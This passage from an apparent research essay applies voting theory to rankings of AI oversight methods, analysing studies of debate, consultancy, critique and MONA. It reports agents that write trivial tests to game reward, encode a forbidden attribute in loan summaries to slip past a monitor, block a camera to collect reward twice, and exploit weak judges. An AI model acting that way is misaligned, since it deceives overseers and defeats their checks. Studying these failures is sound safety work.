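In the last row of the table, profiles with a consistent majority are about twice as common as single-peaked ones. Gordienko and colleagues also tested for group separability and for near-agreement, which they define as any two metrics disagreeing on at most one pair of models. They left out value restriction because they consider it hard to interpret for benchmarks.

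Strict rankings from three metrics produce a majority cycle among three models only if they form one of the two trios that value restriction excludes. So with exactly three voters, a profile has a consistent majority if and only if it is value-restricted. The profiles in the 80.84 percent would therefore stay free of cycles even if the metrics had unequal weights. This equivalence is derived rather than measured, and it fails for larger numbers of voters, as the earlier 6–3–2 split shows.

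The difference between the tests is larger in two other benchmarks, PMLB and OpenML, which compare classifiers (programs that sort data into categories). PMLB uses accuracy and two measures of robustness, and OpenML uses accuracy, training time and testing time. The first row below uses one accuracy metric, speed and brevity.

| Benchmark | Profiles | Meet at least one tested condition | Consistent majority ranking | One option beats all others |
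|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 3,081 (65%) | 3,825 (81%) | 3,965 (84%) |
| PMLB | 63 | 17 (27%) | 51 (81%) | 60 (95%) |
| OpenML | 80 | 4 (5%) | 40 (50%) | 61 (76%) |

On OpenML, only four data sets meet one of the three conditions, but 40 have a consistent ranking. Because there are three metrics, all 40 are value-restricted. A modeller whose diagrams fail the tests for single-peakedness and single-crossing should therefore test for value restriction before concluding that a consistent ranking isn't guaranteed.

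These percentages can't be used as the probability that a family of alignment diagrams is consistent. Each metric measures something designers may want, and a model can be accurate, fast and brief at once, whereas diagrams are competing descriptions of one situation, and at most one of them is exactly right. The percentages also depend heavily on which metrics the researchers combined. The tests and the equivalence for three voters still apply to rankings from diagrams, because they hold for any list of rankings.

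### What to do when every test fails

For profiles that meet none of their conditions, Gordienko and colleagues recommend computing the majority relation directly and reporting it if it is consistent. If it isn't, they recommend checking whether one option beats every other, since a cycle among lower-ranked options doesn't affect the winner. If no option does, they take the Smith set, the smallest group in which every member beats every option outside it. The choice from this set depends on what matters most for the application, such as accuracy.

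On OpenML, the first step succeeds for 40 of the 80 data sets and the second for another 21. For all but one of the remaining 19, the shortlist leaves out at least one of the seven classifiers.

All three steps also work for weighted diagrams, but the results are only as reliable as the weights. The third step may not narrow the choice. When the three schemes with different planning horizons form a cycle, the shortlist contains all three, and the designers need another basis for choosing, such as average value.

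The winner also tends to be more stable than the ranking as a whole. When Gordienko and colleagues let each model's running time vary by up to 5 percent, the original winner was certain to stay first in 92 percent of the profiles that had a consistent ranking, and the whole ranking was certain to stay the same in 81 percent. When they resampled the test questions and recalculated all three metrics, the winner stayed the same in 87 percent of samples on average, and the whole ranking did in 76 percent. Modellers can do a similar check by varying the numbers in each diagram and the weights on the diagrams.

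### Elections and near misses

Real elections seldom meet the conditions exactly. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contains no single-peaked profiles of complete rankings without ties. They also cite studies from 1970 to 1998 that suggest cycles are rare in real elections. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) cite later work that suggests the same, but add that the field as a whole had not accepted the conclusion.

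If cycles are indeed rare, voters must usually avoid them without being single-peaked, possibly because their preferences come close. Researchers measure closeness to a condition in several ways, such as the smallest number of voters or options they must remove for a profile to meet it. For single-crossing, finding the fewest voters to remove is fast, but finding the fewest options is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case. For single-peakedness, the reverse is true. With ten alignment schemes this hardly matters, because a computer can try all 1,024 subsets of them.

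The fewest diagrams to remove is useful to know because it can restore a guarantee. Suppose 20 of 21 equally weighted diagrams form a single-crossing profile and one does not fit. If every pairwise winner among the 20 leads by at least two diagrams, the odd one cannot reverse any result, so the majority over all 21 is consistent. In general, the lead in each pair has to exceed the total weight of the diagrams left out. (This is another derived step.)

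Without such leads, majority voting can produce a cycle even when nearly all the rankings are single-peaked on one line. List and colleagues measure closeness to single-peakedness by the largest share of voters whose rankings are single-peaked on the same line, and their simulations show that cycles become less likely as this share rises. But if 50 of 101 diagrams rank the schemes abc, 50 rank them bca and one ranks them cab, then 99 percent are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, yet a beats b by 51 to 50, b beats c by 100 to 1, and c beats a by 51 to 50. The simulations used random rankings, which seldom split so evenly. A modeller who assigns weights by hand, perhaps giving two rival views equal weight, could easily produce such a split.

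Nearly meeting a weaker condition may not prevent cycles either. Elkind and colleagues mention Irish election data that are nearly single-peaked in two dimensions, but two-dimensional single-peakedness doesn't rule out cycles.

### Whether discussion brings rankings into line

List and colleagues used their measure to test whether discussion makes cycles less likely. Their data came from nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample answers a survey, spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the survey again. The polls covered thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic.

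The share of people with single-peaked rankings on a common line rose by 0.10 on average. It rose from 0.49 to 0.63 on the seven issues that had received the least public attention, all with four options, and hardly changed on the three most familiar issues. On the ten issues with usable knowledge questions, the share rose by 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among the rest.

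Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues. List and colleagues suggest that participants instead came to agree on what the disagreement was about. In their example, people learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They may still prefer different options, but they now place them on the same line, from cheapest to cleanest.

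This finding can apply only to the people who draw causal diagrams. A team that starts with a dozen unrelated diagrams might find after some discussion that most of its disagreement concerns one quantity, such as how often a reviewer fails. It could then order the diagrams by that quantity, as single-crossing requires. The polls instead measured whether people put the options in order. A team may also agree too readily. People's preferences can become single-peaked just because they start to think about an issue in the same way, but a family of diagrams has one parameter only if the other facts really are settled. If the team stops discussing a second uncertain fact, the remaining diagrams may pass every test even though restoring that fact would produce a cycle.

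## Experiments that vary oversight or planning horizon

Several recent experiments measure how supervision methods perform when judges get stronger, questions get harder or agents plan further ahead. Their scores can stand in for V, so each judge or set of questions gives one ranking of the methods. The researchers weren't looking for cycles, so the rankings, reversal counts and verdicts on single-crossing below are derived from the published scores.

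### Planning horizon as a dial

*MONA*, discussed earlier for its causal diagrams, also tests its method of training an agent on immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful each step will be without seeing what it leads to. The baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning on the same feedback, summed over the whole episode.

In the first of three environments, a language model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code and earns reward when the code passes those tests. The ordinary learner wrote correct but trivial tests. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on better, hidden tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its code did better on the hidden tests.

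In the second experiment, a model summarises a loan application and then decides on it from the summary alone. Cash flow matched the correct decision in 70 percent of applications and the applicant's nationality matched it in all of them, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Both agents kept this penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary learner still scored higher than is possible without using nationality, because it described the same finances more negatively for one nationality than for the other. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

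Those two environments have only two steps each. The third is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Here the researchers varied the planning horizon M. The agent maximises its reward over the next M steps and relies on the overseer's approval for everything after that, so M sets how much of the agent's foresight comes from optimisation. Setting M to one step gives MONA, and setting it to the length of the episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

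With accurate approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and longer horizons made agents more likely to block the camera. With enough noise added to the approval, agents with short horizons failed the task, those with medium horizons did it properly, and those with long horizons blocked the camera.

If the schemes are different planning horizons and the unknown θ is the amount of noise in the approval, the grid results look single-peaked, which would rule out cycles. The best horizon gets longer as the noise increases. But *MONA* also gives a small three-step example in which agents that look one step ahead or plan over the whole episode earn 91, the highest possible return, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The middle horizon ranks last, so this ranking is not single-peaked.

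The source of the approval also matters. When approval in the loan environment was based on the decision a frozen model made from the agent's summary, the agent went back to hiding nationality in the summary, even though it still optimised only one step. A family indexed by horizon must therefore keep the source of approval fixed, or two things will change at once, as in the feedback-delay model.

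### Four methods and two sizes of judge

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer in front of a weaker judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. These experiments include a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which weak models judged strong ones. Some newer experiments compare more methods and use more than one judge.

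In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked judges whether a proposed solution to a programming problem was correct. The judge saw the solution either alone or with its proposer's defence (consultancy), a critic's verdict (critique), or a full exchange between proposer and critic (debate). The critic was free to agree with the proposer. The scores below weight performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, and a perfect judge would score 1.

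| Judge | Prompt | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Original | 0.792 | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.787 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Simpler | 0.723 | 0.753 | 0.707 | 0.732 |

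For the Qwen judges, the ranking is critique, debate, consultancy, then solution alone, apart from one tie between critique and debate. None of the six pairs reverses, so the profile is single-crossing. The comparison is clean because the researchers changed only the judge and kept the same solutions and arguments. The larger judge does much better without a critic and about equally well with one, so with the original prompt, debate's lead over consultancy shrinks from 0.14 to 0.03. If this continued with still larger judges, each method without a critic would overtake each method with one exactly once.

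However, two judge sizes can't disprove single-crossing, because a violation requires some pair to reverse twice, which takes at least three sizes.

The gpt-oss judge gives two other rankings. With the original prompt, the solution alone comes first, then debate, consultancy and critique. With the simpler prompt, the order is consultancy, debate, solution alone, critique. These two rankings and the usual Qwen ranking are together value-restricted. But taken two at a time, the three rankings differ on five, four and three pairs of schemes. None of these numbers is the sum of the other two, so no ordering of the rankings makes them single-crossing. This result is fragile because Elasky and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and consultancy, or between critique and the solution alone, for gpt-oss with either prompt.

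### Which kind of ability should order the judges

Elasky and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy in five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The table orders the pairings by how often the judge can solve the tasks alone.

| Judge | Tasks solved alone | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +0.140 |
| Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +0.157 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.002 |
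| gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +0.140 |

Taken at face value, the lead changes sign twice, but the negative value is indistinguishable from zero. The order is also questionable because the first two judges worked on visual logic puzzles and the others on code. Elasky and colleagues found that solo ability doesn't predict where debate helps. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. If we order the pairings by the critic's advantage over the judge, the two without a clear gain come first. That makes the critic's advantage a more promising θ than the judge's ability, though there are only five pairings.

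In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, both before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
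| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

As accuracy before the debate rises, the better method switches four times between debate and direct answers, starting with debate. Only the changes for humans, Gemma and GPT-5.2 are statistically significant, and counting only these leaves two reversals. The researchers arranged for about half of the human participants to hold a false belief about the topic, so the human figure is not a reliable measure of ability. Without the humans, one significant reversal remains.

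Two methods can't form a cycle, but with a double reversal the median judge may favour the wrong one.

### A cycle in measured accuracy

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, studied questions on which two expert models disagreed and one was right. In double consultancy, each expert argues for its answer separately. In debate, they argue against each other and can't change sides. In disagreement resolution, they look for the point on which they differ, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then decides. Here are the results for one judge, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts:

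| Questions | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24.6% | 60.9% | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| SuperGPQA | 18.3% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4% | 58.0% | 34.7% | 38.6% |

If each set of questions gets one vote, resolution beats debate, debate beats double consultancy, and double consultancy beats resolution, each by two to one. The sets run from easiest to hardest for this judge, so the table could represent a family with difficulty as its parameter. As difficulty increases, resolution and debate swap places twice, and the other two pairs of expert methods swap once. The profile is neither single-crossing nor value-restricted. Average accuracy is 61.9 percent for double consultancy, 56.9 percent for resolution and 55.6 percent for debate.

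The cycle may well be due to chance. The gap between resolution and debate is under four points on all three question sets and is never statistically significant. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller sample in which each expert was right about half the time, resolution beat debate on SuperGPQA by 60.6 to 51.6 percent. A cycle requires debate to rank first and resolution last on one question set, so this result removes it. The question sets differ in subject matter as well as difficulty.

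The full study covers two judges, two pairs of experts and three sets of questions, which makes twelve combinations. Resolution beats debate in ten of them and double consultancy in nine. Double consultancy beats debate in eight, and the judge alone always comes last. The majority ranking is therefore consistent, but the three rankings that form the cycle are still present, so a different choice of experts or questions could overturn it.

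Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge when comparing resolution with debate. For the weakest judge on each set, resolution led by 6.3 points on average. For the other two, it trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points. That is one reversal across three levels, and their model suggests a reason. The experts reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini almost always accepted the agreed answer. Accuracy under resolution therefore hardly depends on the judge. Debate always leaves the judge to choose, and the model assumes that better judges choose better. If one curve is flat and the other only rises, they cross at most once. (The last step is a derivation.)

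### One judge with three starting points

Carro and colleagues also compare direct answers, consultancy and debate at three levels. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 with no added belief, with a true general belief about each topic, and with a false one. Direct answers have two figures because the consultancy and debate experiments measured them separately.

| Belief given to the judge | Direct answer | Consultancy | Debate |
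|---|---|---|---|
| False | 11% and 13% | 21% | 8% |
| None | 84% and 85% | 77% | 79% |
| True | 92% and 91% | 75% | 93% |

When the rows are ordered by the judge's initial accuracy, the ranking of each of the three pairs of schemes reverses once, so the profile is single-crossing. The majority ranking is the same as the middle row's, with direct answers first, debate second and consultancy last.

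Consultancy moves the judge's accuracy towards 50 percent, whether it starts above or below. We would expect this if the judge sometimes just follows the consultant, who defended the correct answer half the time. Suppose the judge does so in a share s of cases and otherwise keeps its own accuracy p. Its accuracy is then (1 − s)p + s/2, which is higher than p only if p is below one half. Under this simple model, the ranking of consultancy and direct answers reverses once as p rises. The model also fits the human results, where accuracy started at 51 percent and barely changed under consultancy, falling to 49 percent.

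The results for debate are mixed. A false belief made Claude less accurate after debate, but the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief rose from 4 to 20 percent. A judge with a false belief is also misinformed rather than less able, so varying a judge's beliefs may not be the same as varying the strength of oversight.

The number of judges is another measure of oversight strength. Carro and colleagues compared panels of three and seven AI judges that had all been given true or false beliefs and had read a debate. Accuracy with three and seven judges, respectively, was 63.1 and 64.3 percent for deliberation among different models, 55.3 and 62.1 percent for voting weighted by confidence, 53.8 and 56.3 percent for simple voting, and 50.0 and 48.1 percent for deliberation among copies of one model. The four methods rank in the same order at both panel sizes, but two sizes are again too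 few to show a double reversal.

### What noise does to the count

Measurement error can easily create reversals. Suppose two methods are equally good at all five levels of an experiment, so each measured difference is equally likely to favour either. Of the 32 possible patterns, 22 contain two or more reversals, so noise alone would produce that result about 69 percent of the time.

Small experiments can also pass the single-crossing test by luck. If the rankings of three methods at three levels are random and independent, the profile is single-crossing in the given order 47 percent of the time (17 of 36 cases). The results for Claude's three starting points are therefore weak evidence of a general pattern. The gain from debate in the last row is also only two points.

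The number of levels tested matters too. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compares four methods but uses only one judge model, so it can't show whether their ranking reverses between judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models skill at an oversight task as flat while a system is too weak for the task, rising over a middle range, and flat again once the system has mastered it. Two such curves can cross twice if one starts lower, rises earlier and flattens out below the other. Testing judges only from the two ends would miss both crossings.

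### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares at least three methods across at least three judges that differ only in ability. Such an experiment could use five or more models of different sizes from one family as judges. For each method (direct answers, consultancy, critique, debate and disagreement resolution), every judge would see the same questions, arguments and prompt. The researchers would also need to measure how well each critic and judge can recognise correct answers, so that they could order the judges by the critic's advantage over them as well as by size.

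The main difficulty would be getting a large enough sample. With 976 programming problems, Elasky and colleagues could reliably detect gaps of about three to five points in the two pairings where debate had no clear effect. Detecting gaps half that size would take roughly four times as many problems, and many of the gaps reported above are even smaller. The analysts should resample the questions many times, recompute every ranking each time, and report how often the profile is single-crossing, value-restricted or cyclic.

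An alignment scheme also needs more than accurate judging, because an agent trained on the judgments may learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge was given only the solution, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but reached a slightly higher peak (74.7 percent versus 72.6) and stayed there longer. The better method may therefore depend on how long training lasts.

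A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, and the researchers compensated by adding another round of debate. Debates with different numbers of rounds should therefore count as separate schemes in a ranking. The critic's word limit also matters, because without one the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. A full test would train an agent under each method with each judge and score it against answers that neither the agent nor the judge had seen. Those scores would be a much closer measure of the designers' value than the judge's accuracy is.
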